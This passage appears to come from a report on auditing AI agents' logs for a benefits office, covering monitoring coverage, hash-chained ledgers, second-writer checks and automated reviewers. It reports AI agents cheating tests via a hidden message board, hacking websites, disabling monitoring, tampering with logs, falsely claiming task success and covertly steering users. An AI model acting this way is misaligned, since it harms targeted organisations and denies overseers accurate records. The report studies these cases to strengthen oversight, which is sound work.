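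AI developers have much more elaborate monitoring, but they also limit their claims about it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, finds that the companies report near-complete coverage within stated bounds. According to the report, OpenAI says it monitors its frontier models across "most" deployment settings, while Anthropic's assessment covers its "most-used internal platform".

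Neither phrase gives a fraction. "Most" settings could mean 51 percent or 99 percent, and the share of settings monitored can differ from the share of activity monitored. If a company monitors nine settings out of ten but half of all activity happens in the tenth, it monitors only half of the activity. A "most-used" platform may carry less than half of the work, as when three platforms carry 40, 35 and 25 percent. The real shares may be far higher, and both companies deserve credit for stating a limit at all, but outsiders can't tell how much activity falls outside it.

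Even for its main platform, Anthropic does not report the total number of transcripts (records of agent sessions), so the denominator is missing. Pistillo and colleagues estimate it from other figures. Anthropic's monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. This is a sensible estimate of what the monitor receives, but it doesn't count sessions that never reach the monitor, which are the ones a coverage figure should reveal.

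Coverage can also fall after a company has counted its settings. Pistillo and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and Anthropic's acknowledgement that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring". The benefits office should therefore ask its vendor every month for the number of decisions made in each setting, monitored or not.

### Which actions leave a record

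Within a monitored setting, the parts of an agent often run on different machines. In work published by the US standards institute NIST, Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as one of the challenges of monitoring deployed AI. The office's model might run on the vendor's servers, the harness on the office's own, and the letter service at the contractor. If the connection breaks after the contractor accepts a refusal letter but before the harness logs it, the claimant gets a letter that isn't in the log.

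It also matters whether a coverage figure counts actions or decisions. Claim 48213 involved four actions. If the harness logs each action 98 percent of the time and failures are independent, it logs all four actions in about 92 percent of such claims. A vendor could therefore advertise 98 percent coverage even though about one in 13 of these claims has an incomplete log.

For some actions, an outside party has the clearest record. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, running in separate test environments, used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a repository for open-source software. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, says the outside investigation covered 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI defined as in scope. METR (2026), which investigated jointly with Redwood, had more than 70,000 messages and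 files and about 1,300 transcripts, but says its data was missing a small fraction of the activity related to the attack.

Other researchers then found traces from outside that week. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, examined the public records of a web security service. Urlquery.net scans web addresses that users submit and publishes a report on each. An agent that cannot reach a site itself can have the service open it instead. The researchers found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, dating from November 2025 to September 2026.

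The clearer evidence begins on 6 March, with an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally put a custom program into a web address. From mid-April the same technique appears in thousands of requests. In May and June, agents that had failed to get data by normal means tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of these attempts appears to have succeeded, though the public records leave out private scans.

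A scan report doesn't identify who ordered the scan. Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own, because the targets, tactics and timing match. They don't link the New Mexico attempt to that group, and they are less confident in the evidence from November. The count of 30,000 is therefore unconfirmed and incomplete. On the day the study came out, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

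OpenAI may have had no record of these requests, had records that nobody examined, or known about some of the activity without disclosing it. The last of these happened at least once. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stayed quiet for weeks about a wiki that its agents had turned into a message board. The Transluce study therefore can't show what share of its agents' actions OpenAI logged, but it does show that the seven days the investigators examined were a small part of more than six months of activity.

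The study also suggests two ways an operator could miss such behaviour. The agents were doing ordinary data retrieval, so an operator that watched only its hacking tests would not have been watching them. And since the requests went through urlquery.net, a log of the sites each agent contacted could list that scanning service but not the Australian institute.

Further searches found more activity. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, a follow-up published a week later, Cable and colleagues added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. They found failed hacking attempts on a US Department of Education site and on Canada's national archives, but no case of agents obtaining non-public information. Fortune (2026) reported on 12 more websites, with signs of activity before and after the period covered by the researchers' original report. OpenAI said, in a Reuters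 report carried by Euronext, that its own wider review had so far "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That may well be true, but it does not rule out a good deal of smaller activity.

### How wrong the unrecorded decisions could be

Suppose review has established that at most 0.1 percent of the office's recorded decisions are wrong. The overall error rate is the average of the rates for recorded and unrecorded decisions, weighted by their shares:

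overall error rate = (coverage × error rate of recorded decisions) + ((1 − coverage) × error rate of unrecorded decisions)

Suppose the office records 92 percent of decisions, and at most 0.1 percent of those are wrong. Out of 100,000 decisions, that is at most 92 errors among the 92,000 recorded. If the office knows nothing about the other 8,000, all of them could be wrong, so the overall error rate could be as high as 8.1 percent.

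| If this share of the unrecorded decisions is wrong | Overall error rate is at most |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (same as recorded) | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.17% |
| 10% | 0.89% |
| 100% | 8.1% |

The 8.1 percent in the last row is the highest error rate the evidence allows. It assumes that all 8,000 unrecorded decisions were wrong, which nobody expects. But to use a row with a lower rate, the office needs some evidence about those decisions, and the 92,000 recorded ones can't provide it. Even if reviewers proved that every recorded decision was correct, the limit would fall only from 8.1 to 8.0 percent.

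The records are compatible with any error rate from zero to 8.1 percent, so they can neither confirm nor refute the claim that no more than 1 percent of decisions are wrong. To support the claim from the records alone, the office would need coverage of at least 99.1 percent.

An overall figure can also hide a gap in one kind of decision. If all 8,000 unrecorded decisions were refusals, coverage of the 30,000 refusals would be 73 percent, and as many as 27 percent of them could be wrong. The office should calculate coverage separately for grants and refusals, and for any group of claimants it has reason to worry about.

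### Random gaps and gaps around failures

If records go missing at random, the unrecorded decisions should be wrong about as often as the recorded ones. For example, if the office saved storage by deleting a random 8 percent of its entries, the overall error rate would be about 0.1 percent. The missing records would have little effect on that estimate, although nobody could review the deleted cases.

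Faults rarely work like that, because whatever stops the harness from writing an entry may also cause a wrong decision. Suppose the income register responds slowly one evening. The agent refuses 2,000 claims without an income figure, and the harness runs out of time before it logs them. If half of those refusals are wrong and the other 6,000 unrecorded decisions are no worse than usual, the office has about 1,100 wrong decisions. The error rate is then 1.1 percent, 11 times the rate estimated from the log.

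The omissions at the IRS also followed a pattern, clustering in contracts and criminal investigations. The March agent used the urlquery.net scanning service only after a direct request had failed, so runs that went through the service probably had more problems than average. Gaps can even be deliberate. According to Greenblatt, agents tried to tamper with logs in the Hugging Face incident. The office should assume that records are more likely to be missing around failures until it has evidence otherwise.

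It can start by comparing recorded and unrecorded decisions on facts it has for both, such as the hour, the branch, the outcome and any appeal. If unrecorded decisions are 8 percent of the total but account for 30 percent of successful appeals, they lead to successful appeals about five times as often as recorded ones. Similar rates would be less informative, because appeals reveal few cases that were wrongly granted.

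A random sample from the gap is better evidence. The office could draw 300 of the 8,000 claims from the contractor's and payment system's lists and have caseworkers decide them again from the application forms and the register. If all 300 original decisions turned out to be right, the office could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the 8,000 were wrong. The upper limit on the overall error rate would then fall from 8.1 to 0.17 percent. At an hour per claim, this would take 300 hours.

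But the office can sample only decisions on a list it holds. If the branch with its own agent also posts its own letters and makes its own payments, its 3,000 decisions won't be on any of the office's lists. The office could sample the other 5,000 unrecorded decisions, find no errors and calculate a limit of 0.15 percent for the 97,000 decisions it knows about. Including the branch's decisions would raise the limit to 3.1 percent.

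## Test whether the record is complete and true

The log entry for a refusal can be false. If the income register times out and the agent logs a completed income check anyway, matching letters to log entries won't reveal the error, because every letter has an entry. Financial auditors test for false and missing entries separately. As Zhao notes, the international auditing standard ISA 315 distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the records include every event).

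A "tamper-proof" log is meant to guard only against changes made after the harness wrote it, so it doesn't resolve either concern, though a vendor may offer it as an answer to both.

### What hash chains and signatures protect

In a hash chain, the harness computes a hash of each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

H is the function that computes the hash. In practice, nobody can find a second text with the same hash.

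The log of claim 48213 has four entries, and the first shows a form with two children. Suppose an employee of the vendor changes that entry to one child to hide the agent's mistake. The first hash then no longer matches the entry. Recomputing it invalidates the second hash, which depends on the first, and so on to the end of the log. But an employee with write access can recompute them all. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), a proposal for protecting agents with cryptography, reports less than 15 microseconds per hash, so recomputing a year's log of 400,000 entries would take about six seconds.

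A signature stops outsiders from doing this. The harness uses a secret key to compute a value for each entry. Anyone with the matching public key can check that value, but nobody can produce a valid one without the secret key. An intruder who reaches the stored log but not the secret key therefore cannot hide a change. The vendor still can, because it runs the harness and holds the key.

To guard against the vendor as well, the office needs a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash held by another party. If the ministry receives one every night and the vendor rewrites Monday's entries on Tuesday, the vendor's hash will no longer match the ministry's. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) compares several kinds of checkpoint, from a signed hash to an entry on a public blockchain. It uses the blockchain, which it rates as the most expensive option and the only one that anyone can verify without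 a prior agreement. The office and the ministry can easily make such an agreement, so a signed hash sent every night would be enough.

The checkpoint should also include the number of entries. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, tested a signed chain by tampering with it. The check detected changed identities, times, tools and arguments, as well as forged signatures. It did not detect when entries were deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

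None of this reveals an action that the harness never logged. The omission changes neither the signed log nor an outside checkpoint of it, so both still verify, as in Zhao's two histories of March. A false entry also passes, because the harness chains and signs it too. On the four-level integrity scale that Nian and colleagues use, a signed log gets the top grade even if a whole night of refusals is missing.

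### False records with valid hash chains

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Hearsay* with aider, a harness for programming tasks. They added a hash chain to aider's log and modified aider to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written, stating that every test had passed. All 28 records passed the hash chain check. This result follows from how a hash chain works, so the study's findings about unmodified software are more informative.

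SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It handled calls with unsupported arguments the same way. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9 percent) were missing from the saved records. The missing calls came from 19 of the runs.

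SWE-agent had refused at least 35 of the 37 missing calls, so the gaps mostly concern what the agent attempted, not what it did. Blocked attempts still matter to a reviewer. For example, the office would want to know if the benefits agent had tried to send a refusal before querying the register and the harness had blocked it. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records from five harnesses with an outside account and found 33 that would mislead a reader. SWE-agent had written 31 of them, so the problem depends heavily on the harness.

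Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three frameworks keep an append-only log, meaning that the software can add entries but doesn't change existing ones. One of the three adds a checksum that it computes itself. The other thirteen don't keep an append-only log.

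A language model did this reading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. The main finding rests on these two models, because human checkers re-judged only other properties in the audit. On those, they agreed with the first model on 26 of 33 verdicts, just under the 80 percent the researchers had required in advance. The finding also covers only open-source programming tools, and a commercial vendor of benefits software could do better. The office should ask which records the vendor's own software doesn't write.

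### How often readers notice an altered record

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot a false record without outside evidence. They altered 115 records in one place each, by removing, changing or inventing an entry. They first refined the alterations over five rounds, until a model that saw the original and the altered copy side by side picked the altered one only 57.5 percent of the time. Three AI models and 20 volunteers then judged records one at a time. Three volunteers read each record, and the majority decided.

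| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in five clean records. The volunteers caught 37 percent, but they were acquaintances of the researchers, so trained auditors might do better. Every reader caught a smaller share of removed entries than of invented ones. Claude, for example, caught 66 percent of invented entries and 39 percent of removed ones.

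The researchers also asked two of the models whether the false aider records were faithful. Claude suspected all 14 records with the invented sentence, and DeepSeek suspected 11. Neither could recognise a missing reply. Claude suspected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek suspected 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones.

The same models were much better at explaining a run. Given the harness's record, they correctly named the software fault in 74 to 91 percent of runs. So a reviewer's sensible summary of a case is poor evidence that the record behind it is true.

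The models also overrated their evidence. They had to quote the passages they relied on and label what supported each one. They labelled 87 to 96 percent as resting on more than the agent's own words, but a mechanical check put the share at 41 to 69 percent. Even the lower figures count tool outputs that the harness itself had filed. If an AI reviewer at the benefits office reports that the agent verified a household's income, the reviewer may be relying on the agent's own statement.

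### The Post Office and its Horizon records

For more than a decade, the British Post Office treated its own computer records as proof. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran most of the branches as independent businesses, had to cover any shortfalls Horizon showed. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office had prosecuted about 700 of them.

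In December 2019 the High Court found, in *Bates v Post Office*, that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal, in *Hamilton v Post Office*, quashed 39 convictions in which the prosecution had depended on Horizon's data, without independent evidence that any money was missing. The court dismissed three other appeals because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon.

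The first volume of Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry report, published in July 2025, found that senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors, while the organisation maintained that its data was always accurate. The inquiry also said that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

Horizon is relevant to AI agents because of how the institution used the record. It was conventional accounting software, so its bugs are little guide to how often AI agents err. A hash chain would have preserved false and real shortfalls alike. Evidence from outside Horizon, such as the records of banks and suppliers whose transactions passed through a branch, could have distinguished them. English courts also presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, and subpostmasters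 had little access to the data that might have provided it. A household that disputes a refusal would be in a similar position if the benefits office treated the agent's log as proof.

### How a second writer works

A harness's own log can be false or incomplete, but the harness still has to call the model and act on its surroundings. Dai and colleagues used separate programs to record both activities. One program, placed between the harness and the model, stored every request and reply. Another listed every process that started and every file that changed. Both wrote to a ledger that the harness could not edit, and which used a hash chain with timestamps from a public service to protect its entries.

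Software then compared the harness's record with the ledger, one unit at a time. A unit is a piece of model text, the arguments of a tool call or a tool's output. The comparison runs in both directions:

1. For each unit in the ledger, the software looks for a match in the harness's record. If there is none, the harness left something out.
2. For each unit in the harness's record, it looks for a match in the ledger. If there is none, the harness invented or changed something.

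The benefits office already has potential second writers in the register's operator and the mailing contractor. It could compare their lists with the agent's log in the same way:

| Start from | Look in | What an entry without a match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's list of letters | Agent's log | The agent sent a letter that the log omits |
| Letters in the agent's log | Contractor's list | The log reports a letter that never went out |
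| Register's list of answers | Agent's log | The agent received an income figure that the log omits or changes |
| Income checks in the agent's log | Register's list | The check never happened, or returned a different income |

Comparing in only one direction would miss many faults. In their first test on SWE-agent records, Dai and colleagues looked only for omissions and caught 5 of 20 alterations. On two later sets of SWE-agent records, they compared in both directions and caught 27 of 28 alterations in one set and all 28 in the other.

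It also matters that software makes the comparison. AI readers given the ledger along with the record named the software fault no more often than with the record alone. They cited more evidence from outside the harness, but much of what they took from the ledger was the agent's own statements, and the ledger proves only that the agent made them, not that they are true.

### What the comparison caught

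Dai and colleagues ran four tests on altered records, with stricter conditions in the later ones:

| Records | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runs used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| New runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
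| GPT-5.5 runs, two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The second row shows why the rules need to be final before anyone reads the records. A harness legitimately writes some text that never reaches the model, such as a tool's last output before the run ends. The comparison has to exempt that text, or it will wrongly flag it as invented. The researchers added some of these exemptions after seeing the results. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the comparison wrongly flagged about a third of the clean records.

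The benefits office would have the same problem. If the agent logs a letter at 23:59 and the contractor accepts it after midnight, the two daily lists won't match. The office should write the exemption for such cases in advance, since an exemption added later could also hide a real fault.

For the GPT-5.5 runs in the third row, the researchers fixed all the rules and exemptions before the first run. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of the clean records, but SWE-agent had actually omitted those calls. One of the two missed alterations changed a final test result from failed to passed. That output never went back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic did not contain it.

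The last row reflects a correction that the researchers made after seeing the result. One of the two harnesses stores its record as a database, and the scoring script they had registered could not read the exported copy properly. With the original script, the total would be 47 of 56.

The comparison raised no false alarms on 140 clean records, which is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2 percent. At that rate, the office would investigate about 600 false alarms among its 30,000 refusals each year. The rules were strict enough to flag a clear mismatch, since the comparison flagged all 199 clean records that the researchers checked against the ledger of a different task.

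They also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add fabrications that would escape detection. None of its 65 attempts with new text succeeded, but all 35 attempts that reused a sentence from the record did, because the software checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger, not how many times. A one-line change stopped a record from claiming the same ledger entry twice and defeated all 50 attempts in the second round. The change also caused false alarms on 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. An institution that relies on such a comparison should expect to keep testing and repairing it.

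### When the harness deceives the model too

The harness passes tool results to the model, so it can give the model the same false information that it writes in the log. Dai and colleagues created this case by changing a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The ledger of model traffic therefore also contained the false result. The second part of the ledger revealed the change because the operating system had recorded that the test process failed. The check caught all 11 runs with the changed result and raised no alarm on 14 honest runs.

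In the benefits office, the register might return an income of 1,840 and the harness might pass 1,940 to the agent. The agent would refuse the claim, and both its log and the model provider's copy of the conversation would show 1,940. Only the register's own list would show the correct figure. The office should therefore get its second record from the system where the fact originates or the action takes effect.

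The second writer's operator could also alter the ledger. Dai and colleagues checked their ledger for the 84 GPT-5.5 runs in the main test against the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned only about three-quarters of the calls. The benefits office has an advantage because separate organisations run the register and the mailing service, and neither gains much from hiding the agent's mistakes.

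### What the extra records cost

Sealing a log takes very little time. *Agent Flight Recorder* measured a median of 48 microseconds to record an event with a hash chain. Systems that also check whether an action is allowed take longer. *Proof of Execution* (2026) adds about 2.7 milliseconds per execution, including 0.8 milliseconds to seal the record.

Nian and colleagues report that Aegis takes a median of 8.3 milliseconds for the whole check before an action, including a network request, the policy decision and a signed record. The slowest 1 percent of calls took at least 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so a claimant would not notice the added delay. With four actions per claim, the median delay would add about 55 minutes of processing over the office's 100,000 claims.

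The second writer in *Hearsay* also added little overhead. It delayed each model call by about 1.2 milliseconds, and its main code was about 230 lines long. The ledger took up 2.8 times as much storage as the records it checked, mainly because some harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version. Without those copies, it would have taken up about 1.1 times as much.

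The larger cost for the benefits office would be the staff time needed to arrange regular exports from the register and the contractor, make sure both use the claim number, and investigate the mismatches.

The office should also test whether the log stays complete when something breaks. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a system for enforcing permissions on agents and describes a planned test of it. The test will restart the logging component and interrupt the decision service while the system is running, then count how many of the calls that reached the tools have a log entry. The target is 100 percent, and any gap counts as a defect. The benefits office could run the same test on dummy claims before it gives the agent real ones.

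### Recovering what happened when logs are lost

If the log is lost, the text itself may still help show which agent wrote each part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a method for systems in which several agents write one answer. As each agent generates text, its own secret key slightly shifts its choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern that an auditor with the list of keys can detect. The auditor's software scores each stretch of text against every key and marks where the best match changes from one agent to another.

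Nian and colleagues report that in tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 percent of the text to the right agent. In a test with all agent identifiers removed, it identified the right agent 21.5 to 24.5 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 4.2 percent for other methods. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17 to 25 percent of the time, so this result is no better than guessing unless the test required more than choosing among the agents.

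The method also has to be running before the log is lost, and it recovers only which component wrote which words. It might show that the letter-writing component produced a sentence, but not what income the register returned. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that it can't repair a tampered record or establish whether an action followed policy.

If the agent's log for one day disappeared, the benefits office would still have the records of the second writers, which are the contractor, the portal and the register. Caseworkers could use those records to decide that day's refusals again, though the agent's own steps might be permanently lost.

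### What a second writer cannot show

A second writer records only what passes through it. The mailing contractor can't list a letter that the branch with its own agent posted directly, and the register can't list a check that the agent made in another database. Dai and colleagues made all network traffic pass through their logging program by cutting off every other route, and none of the 84 runs in their main test got around it. Those runs were programming tasks of at most seven minutes in a test environment that the researchers controlled. The office's agent would run all year and exchange data with several organisations, so the office would have more routes to close.

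Two records can also match and both be wrong. If an employer reported the wrong income to the register, the register's list and the agent's log would both contain the error. Comparing them would show that the agent used the figure it received, but not what the household earned.

A true record can describe a wrong decision. For claim 48213, the agent's log would match every outside record, but someone would still have to notice the missing child.

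## Find the wrong decisions in the record

Caseworkers could catch errors like the one in claim 48213 by deciding every claim again from the original documents. At an hour per claim, this would take them 100,000 hours a year, and the office would gain nothing by delegating.

Agents' records can also be very long. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 records of agents attempting cybersecurity exercises, many of them longer than 10,000 words. If each had 10,000 words, a person reading 240 words a minute would need about 4,400 hours to read them all, or more than two years of full-time work.

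Institutions therefore tend to review in stages. An automated reviewer (a simple program or another AI model) reads the records and flags suspicious ones. A filter then drops flags that look like false alarms, and a model may summarise the rest. Finally, people read what is left and decide whether something went wrong. Each earlier stage reduces how much people have to read, but it can also drop a wrong decision, which they then never see.

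### What AI developers report about their own review

Anthropic and OpenAI review the agents that work inside their own companies in this way. Pistillo and colleagues combined figures from two Anthropic publications, including its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues also estimate the total volume of transcripts, which implies that people read at most one in a million. For OpenAI, they use the company's March 2026 account of how it monitors its coding agents, which implies that it escalated between 1 and 10 of every 100,000 internal coding sessions for review.

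Such small shares could be reasonable, because most flags may be false alarms and one misbehaving process can set off hundreds of flags that a person can settle with a single reading. But if 1 percent of Anthropic's flags were right and each of those concerned a separate problem, there would be 1,000 real problems a week, and 50 readings could reach at most 5 percent of them.

The review then depends on how well the filter chooses the 50, and neither company has published a test of that. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". In recursive summarization, a model condenses its own summaries until the text is short enough to read. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

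Reviewers who read a model's summary may also adopt its view. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people making research decisions chose the option their AI agent had covertly favoured. They were taking advice rather than checking a record, so the figure may not apply to reviewers. Even so, the benefits office would do better to show caseworkers the application form and the calculation than a summary of them.

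Anthropic's monitors don't read everything either. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the report, lists the share of each kind of internal activity that they read:

| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent harnesses | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
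| Consequential tool calls from common coding harnesses | Request and output | 25% |
| Other activity with signs of tool use | Request and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Request and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

If an incident leaves ten transcripts in the category sampled at 0.2 percent, random sampling gives the monitor about a 2 percent chance of reading at least one of them. According to ai.rud.is, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misaligned models happened in that category.

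Anthropic's models hacked real websites three times during evaluations in which they had internet access by mistake. A letter to the company from US Rep. Casar's office says the earliest incident, in April 2026, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* cites these incidents against the company's argument that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. This is a strong objection, because the transcripts already existed and Anthropic found the incidents once it had a reason to read them. The sampling rates may have risen since then. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from the end of August, says the company has extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

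Flags can also fail to reach reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a fault that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where about 50,000 outside workers gave feedback on Anthropic's models. A setting that turned off the blocking of dangerous biological requests also turned off the logging of flags. No flag from those platforms could reach a reviewer, so the absence of flags was not evidence that there was no misuse. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse, according to ai.rud.is.

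Some agents have run without any monitoring. Anthropic's staff learned of one only because it had deleted a large number of computing jobs. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher working inside Anthropic got past the company's monitors with modest effort, although METR thinks this would be very hard for current models.

### Whether automated reviewers recognise a wrong result

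*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies "false success", in which an agent reports that it has finished a task but the system's data shows that it has not. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. The main test used 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, and software checked each one by comparing the final state of the database with the correct state. The agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those failures (36 percent) they claimed to have succeeded.

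Advani compared two kinds of automated reviewer. The first was a language model that read the conversation and judged whether the agent had completed the task. He tested five models with several prompts. The second was a small statistical program, trained on labelled conversations, that scored each conversation by its words and word pairs. When each reviewer flagged the 10 percent of conversations it rated most suspicious, the statistical program caught 72 percent of the false successes and the best language-model reviewer caught 13 percent.

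Those two percentages exaggerate the difference, because the reviewers worked on different mixes of cases. Advani's figures imply that about 7 percent of the conversations in the detector's test were false successes, compared with nearly half in the judge's test. When nearly half of the cases are false successes and a reviewer may flag only a tenth of all cases, even a perfect reviewer can catch only about a fifth of the false successes.

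AUROC allows a fairer comparison. It is the probability that a reviewer gives a randomly chosen false success a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real success, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The detector scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training, and the best judge scored 0.64. The detector's flags also improved more on chance. Half of them were right, about seven times the share expected from flagging conversations at random. The judge's flags were right 58 percent of the time, but random flags would have been right nearly half the time.

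The judges relied too much on the agent's tone. They rated a conversation as more complete when it contained phrases such as "successfully updated", regardless of what had happened in the database. The judge that scored best did not see the agent's closing message, and giving it the full task specification left its score almost unchanged. In a second test, Advani showed the reviewers only a list of the calls that coding agents had made. The best judge scored 0.54 and the detector 0.95. The judges tended to treat a long list of calls as a sign of success. The detector had learned that when an agent mostly read data before declaring a task finished, the declaration was often wrong.

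The judges in this study included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better. The detector's score fell to about 0.69 or lower when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. It needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting to get back to about 0.8. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, both the detector and the judges changed their verdict in 20 to 25 percent of cases.

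He recommends using the detector only to choose what people should read, and checking directly against the system's data when the stakes are high. The benefits office can already do this for the agent's income queries by comparing them with the register's list of answers.

Claim 48213 is a different kind of error, because the agent finished the task but used the wrong household size. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI monitors notice this kind of deviation in software projects. They made 500 small changes to programs so that each program no longer did what its documentation said but still passed all its existing tests. One change made a scoring program accept answers that were only similar to the correct one.

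They also tested decisions that real users had objected to. They took 100 recorded programming sessions, cut each one off just before the user complained, and asked the monitor which of the agent's decisions the user should check. In one session, the agent was about to delete saved data that the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues scored the eight monitors, which included recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on how well they identified the decisions and located the evidence for them. No monitor scored above 0.73 out of 1 on any measure for the altered programs, or above 0.61 for the users' objections. Recent models therefore still miss a lot, at least in programming.

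Most monitors did better when software had first grouped related pieces of evidence and linked each to its source. On one measure for the altered programs, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 0.46 to 0.67. The benefits office could similarly place the household size on the form next to the one in the calculation. It doesn't need a model to compare them, since a few lines of ordinary code would have flagged claim 48213. A model is more useful for comparisons that code can't make, such as whether a letter's explanation matches the reason for the refusal.

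In a third test, Sun and colleagues deleted conditions from a project's requirements and asked the monitors to find where the program had settled a question that the document now left open. The office's rules could easily have a similar gap. If they don't say how to count a child who spends half of each week with each parent, the agent will settle the question somehow, perhaps in the same way for every such family. A reviewer who checks only against the written rules will find nothing wrong with those decisions.

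### From flags to confirmed errors

Suppose the agent makes 100,000 decisions in a year, 1,000 of them wrong, and that 92 percent of both right and wrong decisions leave a record. The automated reviewer flags 60 percent of the wrong decisions it reads, which is its detection rate. Caseworkers then read each flagged claim and confirm 80 percent of the real errors among them.

| Stage | Wrong decisions left | Lost at this stage |
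|---|---|---|
| All wrong decisions | 1,000 | |
| Left a record | 920 | 80 |
| Flagged by the automated reviewer | 552 | 368 |
| Confirmed by a caseworker | 442 | 110 |

The office finds 442 wrong decisions, and 558 stand.

The table also shows that improving the automated reviewer would help most. If its detection rate rose from 60 to 80 percent, the office would find 589 wrong decisions instead of 442. Perfect records would raise the number to 480, and perfect caseworkers would raise it to 552.

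The reviewer also flags some correct decisions. With a false alarm rate of 2 percent, it flags about 1,820 of the 91,080 correct decisions on record. Together with the 552 correct flags, that makes about 2,370 flags a year, of which 23 percent are right. In general:

share of flags that are right = wrong decisions flagged ÷ (wrong decisions flagged + correct decisions flagged)

A false alarm rate of 2 percent sounds low, but it applies to a group about 100 times as large as the wrong decisions. Small changes in it therefore have a large effect on the caseworkers' workload:

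| False alarm rate | Flags a year | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,010 | 55% |
| 2% | 2,370 | 23% |
| 5% | 5,110 | 11% |

At an hour per flag, the middle row requires about 46 hours of reading a week. That is manageable, but caseworkers who find nothing wrong in three flags out of four may start reading less carefully, and the 80 percent would then fall.

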